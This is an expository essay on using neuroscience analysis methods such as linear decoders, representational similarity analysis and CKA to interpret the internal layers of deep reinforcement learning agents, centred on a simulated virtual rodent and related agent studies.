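# Using neuroscience methods to interpret the internal representations of deep reinforcement learning agents

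## The agent, its layers and what can be recorded from them

Deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network, by trial and error, to choose actions that bring reward. These networks play video games, control robots and move simulated animals. Because nobody designs the computations inside them, researchers have to work out how they function after training. Some use methods from neuroscience, where researchers have long tried to infer what a brain area does from the activity of many cells. A detailed early example is the virtual rodent, a simulated rat that Merel, Aldarondo and colleagues (2019) presented in *Deep Neuroethology of a Virtual Rodent*. The team, from DeepMind and Harvard, trained one network to control the rat's body in four tasks, recorded the activity of the network's units during those tasks, and analysed the recordings much as they would have analysed recordings of cells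 in a live rat.

### Learning from reward

At each time step, an agent receives an observation from its environment, such as a camera image, and produces an action. The environment then returns a new observation and a reward, which is a single number. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and its Neuroscientific Implications* (Botvinick, Wang and colleagues, 2020) contrasts this with supervised learning, in which the network gets the correct answer for every training example. Because an agent is never given the correct action, it has to try alternatives and find out what reward each one brings. The agent's policy is the rule that turns its observations into actions, or more often into probabilities over actions.

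Rewards can arrive long after the action that earned them, so training aims at the return, the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes it as

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. If a step lasts a tenth of a second, a discount factor of 0.95 makes the agent look about two seconds ahead. The value of a state is the return to expect from it, on average, if the agent keeps to its current policy. Value therefore depends on skill as well as on the situation: the edge of a gap is a good place for an agent that can jump.

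Actor-critic training teaches a policy (the actor) and a value estimate (the critic) side by side. The critic's estimate moves towards the returns that actually follow. The actor's update uses the critic as a yardstick, through a quantity that *V-MPO* (2019), the source of the rodent's policy-update method, defines as the advantage:

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

Here $V(s)$ is the value of state $s$, and $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return after taking action $a$ in $s$ and then following the policy. An action with a positive advantage does better than the agent's average from that state, and training makes that action more likely.

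In deep reinforcement learning, neural networks compute both the policy and the value. Each unit adds up the activities of the units that feed it, weighted by the strength of each connection, and passes the sum through a non-linear function. Its output is a single number, which Botvinick and colleagues compare to a neuron's spike rate. The network learns by changing its connection weights, usually through backpropagation, which works backwards from the output and uses the chain rule of calculus to calculate how each weight contributed to an error. If the designer blocks that backward path at some point, the error doesn't change any weights beyond it. The rodent's network has such a block, which affects how to interpret nearly every later result.

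A recurrent layer receives its own activity from the previous step as part of its input. The activity of all the recurrent units at one moment is called the hidden state, and it carries the agent's memory from one step to the next. An agent in a maze needs this memory because its camera shows only what lies ahead. The rodent's recurrent layers are long short-term memory (LSTM) layers, a common type. Each LSTM unit stores a number called its cell state, and learned gates control how much of the old number to keep, how much new input to add and how much of the result to pass to other units.

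### Why study activity when the weights are there to read

A researcher can read every weight in an agent, but a single weight means little apart from the others, and the weights differ from one training run to the next. According to *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026), recurrent networks trained on the same task end up with widely differing weights but the same arrangement of fixed points, which are states where the network stays if its input does not change. Their similarity is therefore easier to see in how their activity changes over time than in their weights. The standard demonstrations use small networks on simple problems, such as storing a few bits or generating a sine wave, and it is unclear how far the result extends to an agent with a body.

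The weights can sometimes be interpreted too. *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models* (2025) cites recent work that traces computations to the connections between units. This has worked best when the weight matrix has low rank, meaning that a few simple patterns account for all of the connectivity.

Neuroscientists came to population activity by another road, mostly because single cells had disappointed them. The traditional approach, as Almani, Lazzari and colleagues (2025) recount in *Embodied sensorimotor control*, was to write one cell's response as a function of outside variables such as limb speed or muscle activity:

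$$r(t) = f(m_1(t), m_2(t), \dots, m_n(t))$$

Cells in the motor cortex do not cooperate. Their responses mix several movement variables with time, in ways that vary from cell to cell, and it is hard to say what even one of them computes. The newer approach treats the firing rates of all $N$ recorded cells as one point in a space with $N$ axes. As the animal moves, the point traces a path. Often the path keeps to a few dimensions (three were enough to separate the targets in one study of reaching monkeys), and researchers then look for the rule that drives the point along:

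$$\tau \, \dot{h}(t) = f(h(t)) + s(t)$$

The rate of change of the population state $h$ depends on the state itself and on outside input $s$, with $\tau$ setting the speed. This equation is a hypothesis about how a brain area behaves, but a very similar equation defines a recurrent network, which is a large part of why neuroscience tools can also be applied to these networks.

Experimental conditions are also much better in an artificial agent than in an animal. An electrode array records only a small sample of the cells in a brain area, with measurement noise, and an animal never repeats its behavior exactly. In the virtual rodent, Merel and colleagues could log every unit along with everything the agent sensed and did. The units themselves have no noise. Variability comes from the policy, which draws its actions at random from a distribution, and it reaches the network when the agent senses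 how its body has moved. If a researcher fixes the random draws, the same episode repeats exactly, so they can change one unit and attribute any later difference to that change.

The agent's wiring is also known, as is the training objective of each part, which is specified in the code. Neuroscientists have no such record for a brain region like the striatum. Merel and colleagues used the known objectives to test their methods, judging the analyses partly by whether they recovered each layer's objective without being given it. If a method fails on a network whose objectives are known, there is little reason to be confident in its results on a rat's brain.

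### The rodent's body and its four tasks

The virtual rodent is modeled in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. To set its proportions, the team weighed the body parts of two dissected laboratory rats and measured limb and bone lengths in seven. The body has 38 controllable degrees of freedom, so the agent must output 38 numbers at every time step. The tail, spine and neck have too many joints to control separately within that limit, so simulated tendons there move several joints together.

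A colour camera on the head provides vision as an image of 64 by 64 pixels. Body sense covers joint angles and their speeds, the state of the tendons, the positions of head and paws relative to the pelvis, touch in the paws, which way is up, and the body's own velocity, rotation and acceleration. In the public version of the body, released with DeepMind's control-task library and described in *dm_control* (2020), body sense takes up 107 numbers, compared with 12,288 for the image. A real rat has many more muscles and touch sensors than the model, which also lacks whiskers, hearing and a sense of smell.

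One network had to master four tasks:

- In "gaps run" the agent runs along a corridor and jumps over gaps, earning reward for keeping to a target speed.
- In "maze forage" it collects blue orbs in a maze. Each orb gives a reward and nothing else does.
- In "bowl escape" it climbs out of a hilly, bowl-shaped region, with a reward proportional to its distance from the centre.
- In "two-tap" it finds an orb in an open field, touches it with a forepaw, and touches it again 800 milliseconds later, give or take 100. Both touches earn reward, and a mistimed second touch brings a time-out.

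Unlike the other tasks, the two-tap task tests timing. The agent has to track the interval between taps, either in its hidden state or by filling it with a movement that always takes the same amount of time.

The agent received no signal identifying its current task and had to infer the task from what it saw. This should be easy, since a corridor, a maze, a hilly bowl and an open field look very different. But because they look so different, a layer whose activity changes between tasks may be representing the task or may only be responding to the scenery.

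*Critic Regularized Regression* (2020) also used all four tasks as a benchmark for agents that learn from stored data, and counted them among its hardest problems because of their 38-dimensional action space.

### Core and policy

A small network compresses the camera image into a set of features, and another does the same for body sense. Both sets go into the core, an LSTM layer whose output is used to estimate value. The core's output also goes to the policy layers, a stack of one to three more LSTMs, the last of which produces the action. The policy layers also receive body sense and the compressed features directly, so they do not depend on the core for information about where the paws are. In the recordings Merel and colleagues show, each recurrent layer has 128 units.

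Many copies of the agent acted in parallel and stored their experience, and a central learner used it to update the weights. Bowl escape was the hardest task. For that task, the team first trained a specialist, then added a weak training term that pulled the four-task agent's policy towards the specialist's, a technique called kickstarting. With kickstarting, agents trained from different random starting points (seeds) solved all four tasks more reliably, which made it easier to compare versions with one, two or three policy layers.

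The policy layers receive activity from the core, but policy errors do not propagate back to it. The core's weights change only in response to errors in the value estimate. Learning to jump better can still alter the core indirectly, because the agent then has different experiences and collects different rewards. The policy layers can use only the information that the core provides.

Similarity analyses of this agent found that the core and policy encode different things, but much of that difference was therefore built into the design. Later work on other agents also suggests that design affects what each part encodes. In *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025) compared agents whose actor and critic share one internal representation with agents that have a separate one for each. They measured mutual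 information, which is how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. In agents trained on Procgen, a set of video games with randomly generated levels, a separate actor representation had 23% more information than the shared one about which action the agent had just taken, while a separate critic representation had 48% less. Information linking one moment to the next was 96% lower in the actor and 324% higher in the critic.

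Information about value, however, rose in both the actor (by 37%) and the critic (by 41%), so a layer trained only to act can still carry a good deal of information about future reward. The rodent falls between the two designs that Garcin and colleagues compared, because it has separate training signals but its policy reads the critic's layer. Some specialisation was therefore to be expected, though not its exact form. Merel and colleagues treat the broad match (core for value, policy for movement) as validation of their methods. It is harder to predict from the design how the policy layers organise movement and whether they reuse the same patterns across tasks.

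### Recording the agent and mapping its behaviour

For each version of the network, the team logged 25 trials per task, 100 in all. They recorded the cell activity of every LSTM unit in the core and policy, the sensory inputs, the joint angles, the body movements and the actuator forces.

Such an analysis needs a description of behaviour as well as recorded activity. A table of joint angles describes behaviour poorly, because a movement such as a leap can be recognised only over a stretch of time. Merel and colleagues applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the few directions in which data vary most, to the joint angles and separately to the joint positions. They kept the top 15 components of each, which gave 30 numbers for posture. They then used a wavelet transform to measure how strongly each posture component was oscillating at 25 different frequencies from moment to moment,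 and used PCA to reduce the result to another 30 numbers for movement.

They did the second step over three frequency ranges. The fast range, 5 to 25 Hz, captures changes that repeat every 40 to 200 milliseconds. The slow range, 0.3 to 5 Hz, captures those that repeat every 200 milliseconds to about 3 seconds. An intermediate range spans 1 to 25 Hz. The slow range includes single strides as well as much longer manoeuvres, because the rodent gallops at 4 to 5 strides per second.

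Posture and intermediate movement together make 60 numbers for each moment. The team fed these to t-SNE, an algorithm that places similar points close together on a flat map, then divided the map into clusters and named them by eye. Running, jumping, rearing, climbing and spinning each occupied its own region. Because t-SNE preserves neighbourhoods much better than long distances, the map can be used to look up what the agent is doing but should not be used to measure how different two behaviours are.

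The agent gallops at the same frequency as laboratory rats, although it was not trained to do so. Its detailed movements do not match those of rats, and *A latent control model for realistic rodent motion* (2026) describes them as often unnatural. This is no great obstacle to understanding how this particular agent works. Aldarondo, Merel and colleagues (2024), in *A virtual rodent predicts the structure of neural activity across behaviours*, trained a successor to imitate real rats, which made it possible to compare the network with brain recordings.

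Even before any units were examined, the description showed that the agent was combining similar small movements into different longer ones. Joint speeds and actuator forces largely overlapped across the four tasks, while movement on the slow timescale differed more from task to task.

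## What it means for a layer to encode something

Neuroscientists often write that a brain area "encodes" a variable such as running speed. Usually they mean only that its activity varies with running speed in some regular way. That is a statistical relation, and it can hold whether or not the animal makes any use of it. Applied to a layer of an agent, the word covers at least three claims:

- A researcher can decode the variable. Given the layer's activity at some moment, a simple model can work out the variable's value.
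- The layer's geometry resembles the variable's. Situations that are alike in the variable produce similar activity, and situations that differ in it produce different activity.
- The agent uses the variable. If the layer carried a different value, the agent would act differently.

One of these claims can be true when another is false. The virtual rodent's body sense feeds into its core layer, so a decoder might well recover the angle of the left knee from the core even if nothing downstream depended on it. Decoders test whether information can be recovered from a layer's activity, and representational similarity analysis (RSA) tests the claim about geometry. To test whether the agent uses the information, a researcher has to silence or overwrite units and see how the agent behaves.

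### Decoders

A linear decoder predicts a variable from a weighted sum of unit activities. Suppose a researcher has recorded a layer at $M$ moments. The activity forms a matrix $X$ with one row per moment and one column per unit, and the variable's values form a list $z$. The decoder is a list of weights $w$, one per unit, and fitting it means finding weights that bring $Xw$ close to $z$. The common version, ridge regression, minimises

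$$\frac{1}{M}\lVert z - Xw\rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert w\rVert^2$$

The first term is the prediction error. The second penalises large weights, which makes it harder for the decoder to fit chance patterns in the recording, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty.

A more powerful decoder would recover more, but it would be unclear how much of the processing was done by the layer and how much by the decoder. A deep network can find an orb in raw camera pixels, so finding one from a layer's activity would reveal little about the agent. A linear decoder can do only what one unit in the next layer does before applying its non-linear function. Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, state the premise that whatever a linear decoder can recover from a layer is readily accessible to the layers immediately downstream.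 If the decoder fails, the layer may still hold the information in a form that takes more computation to extract.

A decoder with as many weights as there are time steps can usually match any list of numbers, including random ones. Researchers therefore score it on time steps held out of the fit. It is better to hold out a whole stretch of time than to pick steps at random, because activity changes little from one step to the next and each randomly chosen step would have a near copy in the training data. Researchers also need to compare the score with a baseline, such as the error of a guess that ignores the activity.

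### Decoding position in ForageWorld

In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) used ridge decoders to look for memory and planning in a foraging agent. Their environment, ForageWorld, is a survival game on a 96 by 96 grid, with a new layout in every episode. The agent sees only a 9 by 11 window around itself and its own health, reserves and inventory. It has to find cows to eat and lakes to drink from, sleep when tired, and avoid predators. Cows drift away from fixed points and run out locally, so the agent must leave a patch and return later. The reward at each step is 0.1, plus 0.1 for each of health, food, drink and energy that is above half its maximum, and minus 0.1 for each that is below.

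The agent has one recurrent layer of 512 gated recurrent units, which are simpler relatives of the rodent's LSTM units. The policy and the value estimate are both computed from this layer, and training either one updates it, whereas in the rodent only value errors update the core. The team trained the agent for 3 billion steps with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard method that adjusts the policy directly. When they replaced the recurrent layer with one that had no memory, agents got stuck in small loops and died much sooner.

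Trained agents explored a new arena in widening loops around their starting point, then switched to fairly direct trips back to food patches. The team fitted a statistical model to 7,978 of these return decisions by five agents. Agents were much more likely to return to patches they had visited recently or where they had seen many cows, and somewhat less likely to return to patches where they had met predators.

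Besides an action and a value estimate, the agent output an estimate of its position relative to where it started. An extra training term, called an auxiliary loss, penalised the squared distance between this position estimate and the true position. The term had a small weight (0.025), but its gradients still helped train the same 512 units.

The team trained a separate decoder for each time offset to predict, from the current hidden state, two coordinates for the agent's position that many steps in the past or future. They fitted the decoders on the first 75% of each episode and tested them on the last 25%. The decoders beat a baseline based on the agent's average displacement for positions up to 50 to 100 steps into the past and the future, and a single decoder worked across many arenas. They could predict position relative to the starting point, but did no better than chance on position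 relative to the agent's own body. The decoders relied on partly different units for past and future positions. Decoding was moderately better in agents whose weights the team had pruned by 90% during training.

The most informative result came from agents trained without the auxiliary loss. Position decoding fell to chance in these agents, but their movement patterns hardly changed. They did as well as the other agents in small arenas and worse in large ones.

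Simmons-Edler and colleagues conclude that agents can show planning-like behaviour "purely through emergent dynamics", without a world model (a learned component that predicts how the environment will respond to actions). The agents were given no such component, but the researchers trained the hidden state to make position readable by a small output network, and then read position out of it. As the researchers acknowledge, the reward-based objective alone did not produce this code for position.

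The future decoding may not be evidence of planning, even though nobody trained the agent to report its future position, because an agent's current position limits where it can be later. The arena has edges, and these agents often return to their starting point. An agent at the far eastern edge will probably be further west in 100 steps, whether or not it plans to go there. A decoder that recovered only the current position could therefore beat a baseline of average displacement. A better comparison would be a decoder given only the agent's current position and its last few moves. If a decoder given the hidden state predicted the future position more accurately, the difference would be evidence about the agent's intentions.

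The agents return to good patches from beyond their field of view, and this behavioural evidence stands because it doesn't depend on the decoders. But agents without the auxiliary loss moved in much the same way, so a linear code for position can't be necessary for that behaviour, at least in small arenas. The drop in large arenas suggests that the code helps with longer trips. This evidence is indirect, because the auxiliary loss changed the training of the whole layer and may have helped in other ways.

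### Comparing what two systems treat as alike

RSA doesn't try to predict a variable. It compares two systems by asking which situations each of them treats as similar. Neuroscientists developed it partly because two brains, or a brain and a model, have no matching cells to compare one by one. The procedure is short:

1. Choose a set of $n$ situations, such as pictures shown to an animal.
2. Average the population activity in each situation, which gives $n$ points in the space with one axis per unit.
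3. Calculate the similarity of every pair of points, which gives a table of $n$ rows and $n$ columns.
4. Do the same for the other system, and measure how well the two tables agree.

The other system can be another layer with a different number of units. It can also be a description of the situations, such as the joint angles in each, in which case the comparison measures how closely the layer's geometry matches that description.

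The rodent's behaviour is continuous, so it doesn't come divided into separate situations the way a set of pictures does. Merel and colleagues divided it by clustering. They used eight descriptions of behaviour, including joint angles, joint speeds, actuator forces, and movement on the slow, intermediate and fast timescales. For each description they ran k-means clustering, an algorithm that repeatedly assigns every moment to the nearest of $k$ centres and then moves each centre to the average of its moments. They set $k$ to 50, which sorted the moments of the experiment into 50 clusters. They then averaged each layer's activity and the behavioural description over the moments in each cluster, and compared the two 50 by 50 tables of similarities between clusters.

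This works, but the averaging removes any variation within a cluster. Each description also has its own 50 clusters, so a layer's scores for forces and for joint angles come from different sets of situations. Merel and colleagues acknowledge that the natural units of behaviour are unclear and that there are probably many ways to divide it.

To compare the tables they used linear centered kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced for comparing neural networks. Let $X$ hold the activity of one system, with a row for each situation and a column for each unit, and let $Y$ hold the other system's units or features for the same situations. Subtract from every column its own mean, so that each column adds up to zero. Then

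$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^{\mathsf T}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\mathsf T}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\mathsf T}Y\rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$, the Frobenius norm, is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Each entry of $Y^{\mathsf T}X$ measures how far one unit and one feature rise and fall together across situations. The link to RSA is an identity:

$$\lVert Y^{\mathsf T}X\rVert_F^2 = \langle \mathrm{vec}(XX^{\mathsf T}), \mathrm{vec}(YY^{\mathsf T})\rangle$$

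The matrices $XX^{\mathsf T}$ and $YY^{\mathsf T}$ are the two similarity tables, with the dot product as the measure of similarity, and the right-hand side multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the results. CKA is therefore the cosine of the angle between the tables. It runs from 0 to 1. (The appendix of the rodent paper prints a slightly different formula, which leaves out the square in the numerator. It looks like a misprint, since under that formula a layer would not in general score 1 when compared with itself.)

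Rotating the population activity or multiplying all of it by a single number does not change the score, but stretching some directions more than others does. Kornblith and colleagues deliberately made the score sensitive to such stretching. They proved that a measure that ignores it gives the same score to every layer with at least as many independent units as there are situations. They also found that networks trained from different random starting points share their large principal components, so the relative size of different directions is worth keeping.

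### A small example

Merel and colleagues write that the strength of the match between the two tables "directly reflects" how well a linear decoder could distinguish the situations. An example with two units and three behaviours shows where this goes wrong. The numbers are activity and feature values after subtraction of the mean:

| | Running | Rearing | Spinning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
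| Unit 2 | 1 | −2 | 1 |
| Feature | 2 | −1 | −1 |

Multiplying the feature by unit 1 and adding across behaviours gives $2 + 0 + 1 = 3$. The same sum for unit 2 is $2 + 2 - 1 = 3$. So $Y^{\mathsf T}X = (3, 3)$, and its squared norm is 18. The two units have squared lengths of 2 and 6 and are uncorrelated, so $\lVert X^{\mathsf T}X\rVert_F = \sqrt{2^2 + 6^2} \approx 6.32$. The feature's squared length is 6. Hence

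$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{18}{6.32 \times 6} \approx 0.47$$

That is a middling score. Yet a linear decoder recovers the feature exactly, as 1.5 times the first unit plus 0.5 times the second:

$$1.5\,(1, 0, -1) + 0.5\,(1, -2, 1) = (2, -1, -1)$$

The CKA score is middling because the feature has the same value for rearing and spinning, while the layer's activity is very different in the two. In the space of the two units, rearing and spinning are about 3.2 apart, while running and spinning are only 2 apart. The layer's activity varies mostly along a direction that has little to do with the feature. This variation lowers the CKA score, but a decoder can ignore it.

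The score also depends on the scale of each unit. If the first unit's activity were 1.5 times as large and the second's half as large, CKA would rise to 0.79. The layer would still contain the same information, and the next layer could cancel the change by adjusting its weights.

Harvey and colleagues showed how CKA relates to decoding. For any target $z$, a linear readout can be fitted from each of the two systems, with a penalty on the size of the weights but not on the size of the readout. The best weights are then proportional to $X^{\mathsf T}z$ for one system and $Y^{\mathsf T}z$ for the other. Averaging the agreement between the two readouts over random targets that are uncorrelated across situations and have equal variance, then normalising, gives exactly linear CKA. The score therefore measures how far two systems support similar readouts on average, over targets not chosen for relevance.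 It doesn't measure how well a particular feature can be decoded. In the example, this kind of readout weights both units equally and produces values proportional to $(1, -1, 0)$, a poor copy of the feature that an ordinary decoder recovers perfectly.

Perfect decoding is easy in this example because two independent units can match any feature over three behaviours. The rodent analysis has the same problem on a larger scale, since each layer has 128 units and there are only 50 clusters. A linear decoder fitted to the cluster averages could probably match every behavioural feature without error, in which case its fit could not be used to rank them. CKA has the advantage that it can still rank the features. A proper decoding test would fit the decoder to some of the thousands of individual moments and test it on the rest.

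Small samples also inflate CKA. If two tables of independent random numbers each have 50 rows, and one has 128 columns (like a layer) and the other 30 (like a set of movement features), their CKA is about 0.5 on average. Real activity is much more correlated, which lowers the chance level. It would be roughly 0.1 if each table varied in only about five independent directions. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) examines this bias, which gets worse as units outnumber situations. Merel and colleagues give no chance level for their scores, so comparing layers on the same features is safer than relying on the absolute values.

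### What the rodent's layers resemble

Merel and colleagues first measured how quickly each layer's activity changes. They took each layer's top ten principal components and calculated how much of the variation fell at each frequency. Core units typically fluctuated over 1 to 10 seconds. Policy units were more active on timescales under a second, and the spectra had peaks at the frequency of locomotion.

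The similarity analysis agreed with the spectra. Policy layers matched fast movement better than the core did. The core matched movement moderately, and matched slow movement better than fast. This held for most versions of the network, whether they had one policy layer or three. The fast-movement features measure how strongly the body is oscillating, so a layer can match them by grouping together all the moments of vigorous movement, without tracking each swing of a leg.

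Networks with three policy layers also showed a gradient, with the first policy layer matching slow movement more strongly and the last matching fast movement more strongly. Merel and colleagues call this "somewhat consistent" with a hierarchy in which early layers deal with longer stretches of behaviour and later layers fill in the details. Their caution is appropriate because all three layers had broadly similar profiles, and the gradient was smaller than the contrast between core and policy.

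No layer, not even the last, strongly encoded joint movements or actuator forces. The layers resembled posture and whole-body behaviour more than they resembled forces. Merel and colleagues infer from this that representing behaviour is useful for choosing actions from moment to moment. They connect the finding to a long argument in neuroscience about whether the motor cortex represents muscle forces or something more abstract.

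This is reasonable as a claim about geometry, but it would be wrong, or at least unsupported, as a claim about information. The last policy layer drives the actuators, so it must carry most of the information needed to set them. In the small example, a feature was perfectly decodable at a CKA of 0.47, and a layer of 128 units that handles many variables at once can score much lower than that on each of them. The forces may occupy a few directions in which activity varies little, with the rest of the activity reflecting posture, rhythm and context. Merel and colleagues suggest that different subspaces of a layer may encode different features. Training a linear decoder for force on each layer and testing it on held-out data would settle whether the information is there.

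### Other measures, other answers

The rodent's scores all come from one measure, and a growing number of studies show that the choice of measure can change the result. In a 2024 preprint, since revised, Soni, Srivastava and colleagues argue that conclusions about how well networks match brains depend strongly on the similarity measure. Simmons-Edler and colleagues cite the original version as one reason to put behaviour first and not rely on similarity scores. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) cites the latest version, from July 2026.

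The problem also affects recurrent networks trained on tasks, which are more like the rodent than the image classifiers in most of these studies are. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) compared such networks with recordings from monkeys. Which network was most like the brain data depended on the measure, and so did whether the networks did better or worse than simple baselines made from altered copies of the data. What counts as a good score also varied with the measure and the dataset, so there is no general threshold for an impressive match.

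Measures that compare networks with behaviour don't resolve the disagreement. *How aligned are different alignment metrics?* (2024) examined image-recognition models, 95 of them from the public benchmark Brain-Score. Correlations between the models' scores for similarity to brain activity and their scores for similarity to human behaviour were low and sometimes negative. According to *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence* (2024), it remains an open question which measures capture differences that matter for behaviour.

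Some of the disagreement arises because regression scores and geometric scores measure different things, as Alex Williams points out in The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics*. A regression score measures whether one system carries the information needed to reconstruct the other, and it can be high in one direction and low in the other. A geometric score such as CKA is symmetric and measures whether the two systems organise information in the same way. RSA and CKA are formally equivalent once RSA includes mean subtraction, so agreement between them is not extra evidence. Williams recommends reporting several measures that capture different things.

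Even when similarity measures agree, they can all miss a difference between networks. In *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to classify handwritten digits. In some, they added a training term that pushed each unit to respond mainly to one digit. Accuracy stayed at about 98.5%. They then compared these specialised networks with ordinary ones, using 20 seeds for each kind. Average CKA was 0.976 for both, and RSA barely changed (0.958 for ordinary networks, 0.961 for specialised ones). But a measure of how units are organised by their responses fell from 0.958 to 0.502. On heavily blurred digits, the ordinary networks averaged 31.8% correct and the specialised ones 28.2%.

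That behavioural difference is modest, and digit classifiers are very different from a simulated rat. Still, the result limits what one can conclude from the similar profiles of the rodent's policy layers. Those layers could match the same behavioural features to the same degree while their units have quite different roles.

The contrast between core and policy in the rodent is fairly safe from these objections, because it appears across seeds and architectures and the frequency analysis supports it independently. The gradient across policy layers and the weak match to forces depend more on CKA, and a second measure could well change those results.

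### How the learning objective shapes geometry

The rodent's core and policy layers differ in both their inputs and their training signals, so we can't tell from the rodent alone which of these produced the difference in geometry. Halvagal, Lee and Chung (2026) ran a cleaner comparison in *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL*. They trained two networks, with the same architecture up to the output, on the same maze, modelled on a labyrinth used in mouse experiments. Both networks learned to solve it, one with PPO and the other with a deep Q-network (DQN), a method that estimates the value of each action and takes the one with the highest estimate.

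The team then asked which pairs of locations each network treats as alike. Two locations might share the same best action, such as "go left". Or they might play the same role in the task. The formal version of sharing a role is a symmetry that relabels states and actions without changing the task:

$$P(s,a,s') = P(g_s s,\, g_a a,\, g_s s'), \qquad r(s,a) = r(g_s s,\, g_a a)$$

Here $P$ is the probability of moving from state $s$ to $s'$ after action $a$, $r$ is the reward, and $g_s$ and $g_a$ relabel the states and actions. In a two-by-two grid with the goal in the top right corner, the top left and bottom right squares are equivalent in this sense, because moving right from the first corresponds to moving up from the second.

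For each kind of pair, the team averaged the cosine similarity of the network's activity at the two locations and compared it with the average over all pairs. In the DQN, locations with the same role had similar activity, but locations with the same best action did not. The PPO network showed the opposite pattern. Overlap between the two kinds of pair can't explain the PPO result, because only 5% of the pairs that share a best action also share a role.

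DQN and PPO differ in their training data as well as their objectives. DQN learns from stored past experience, while PPO learns only from what its current policy has just done. To separate the effects of data and objective, Halvagal and colleagues trained a third network with deep SARSA, which learns values like DQN but from fresh experience like PPO. Its geometry resembled DQN's, which suggests that the objective is the main cause of the difference in geometry between DQN and PPO.

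The pattern also appeared, more weakly, in a pole-balancing task and in the video game Pong. It may also affect how well networks transfer between tasks. When the team moved networks from one Atari game to another, prior training mostly helped DQN, but mostly had no effect on PPO or hurt it. This is a correlation, since nobody has yet changed a network's geometry alone and measured transfer.

DQN may have learned something simpler than symmetry. In this maze, locations with the same role also have the same value, so a network that groups locations by value would produce the same result. On that reading, a layer trained to estimate value organises its activity by value, while a layer trained mainly to act organises it by action. The rodent's core and policy layers fit this reading. But Halvagal and colleagues studied networks without recurrence, used only cosine similarity, and caution that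 their method would need to be extended for agents with memory and a partial view.

In their PPO network, value was also decodable from layers whose geometry barely reflected it. The network computes its value estimates from the same layers as its policy, and those estimates were usable, though less accurate than DQN's, so the layers must carry some information about value. Yet locations that play the same role in the task, and so have the same value, had little similarity in activity. A researcher who had only the similarity scores might have concluded that the network didn't represent value at all.

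## Following groups of units across behaviours and tasks

A similarity score for a whole layer doesn't show which units produce it, or whether the same units have the same function when the agent moves to another task. To find out, researchers choose a group of units to analyse together, called a subpopulation, and follow it from one behaviour or task to the next. The results depend a good deal on how they choose the group.

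### Three ways to choose a group

The simplest way to choose a group of units is to take a whole layer, as Merel and colleagues did when they compared the virtual rodent's core with its policy. A layer is a real division of the network because the designers built it. But it contains the same units whatever the agent is doing, so treating it as one group can't reveal specialisation within it.

A researcher can also choose the units whose activity changes most during a behaviour. Merel and colleagues did this before silencing units, ranking them by how strongly their activity changed while the agent reared or made a spinning jump. They measured each unit's activity in standard deviations from its own average, so a unit that barely fluctuates can rank as high as one that fluctuates a lot.

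The third way is to fit a linear decoder for some variable and keep the units with the largest weights, whether positive or negative.

A layer with two units is enough to show how these choices disagree. Suppose unit A responds to both running and turning, so that its activity is the running speed $r$ plus the turning speed $q$, while unit B responds only to turning:

$$A = r + q, \qquad B = q$$

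Running speed is then $A - B$, and turning speed is just $B$. If running and turning vary independently, the groups come out as follows:

| How the researcher chooses | Running group | Turning group |
|---|---|---|
| By layer | A and B | A and B |
| By response | A | A and B |
| By decoder weight | A and B | B |

Unit B never responds to running, but the running decoder has to include it to subtract the turning signal from unit A. The turning decoder gives A no weight, even though A responds to turning, because B carries the same information without the running signal mixed in. Neither method is wrong, since a unit's response describes what makes it active, while its decoder weight describes how to combine it with the other units to recover a variable.

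Both methods' results for a unit also depend on factors outside it, such as the agent's behaviour or the other units in the layer. If the agent always turned as it ran, B would appear to respond to running. If the layer contained an exact copy of A, ridge regression would split A's weight of 1 evenly between the two, and a researcher who kept only weights above 0.75 would drop both from the running group.

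### The same behaviour in different tasks

Keeping track of a unit is easy in an agent because the unit keeps the same index and its weights stay fixed during the recording. In an animal, researchers have to find the same cell again in each session, and a mismatch would look like a cell that had changed its response. Makino (2022), in *Arithmetic value representation for hierarchical behavior composition*, imaged cells in the mouse cortex over many sessions. Makino matched the cells by marking landmarks in the images by hand, using software to shift and rotate each image onto a reference, and then checking the results by hand.

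The harder problem is that an agent's behaviour differs between tasks. The rodent climbs in the bowl and jumps in the corridor, so a difference in activity between those tasks may reflect only a difference in movement. Merel and colleagues had already sorted the agent's behaviour into 50 clusters, so for each pair of tasks they compared activity only over the clusters that occurred in both. They averaged a layer's activity over each of these clusters, separately for the two tasks. From these averages they built one similarity matrix per task, then compared the two matrices with centered kernel alignment (CKA).

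The policy layers encoded shared behaviours relatively similarly across tasks, especially when the clusters came from fast movement. In the last policy layer, the match was clearest between maze forage and two-tap, and between gaps run and maze forage. The core's encoding varied more across tasks for almost every description of behaviour. The team also mapped the activity with multidimensional scaling, which places points on a flat surface to preserve the distances between them. Core activity formed largely separate regions for the four tasks, while policy activity overlapped for some of them.

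Merel and colleagues conclude that the core engages task-specific strategies by reusing shared motor activity in the policy. The CKA scores alone don't show that the agent reuses the same units. A layer could use half its units in the maze and the other half in the corridor and still score a perfect 1, as long as the pattern of similarities between movements stayed the same. For running, the team also averaged each unit's activity in the last policy layer over 200 milliseconds around the middle of a stride, and found that the units peaked in largely the same order across tasks. This is good evidence of reuse, though only for running and only in that layer.

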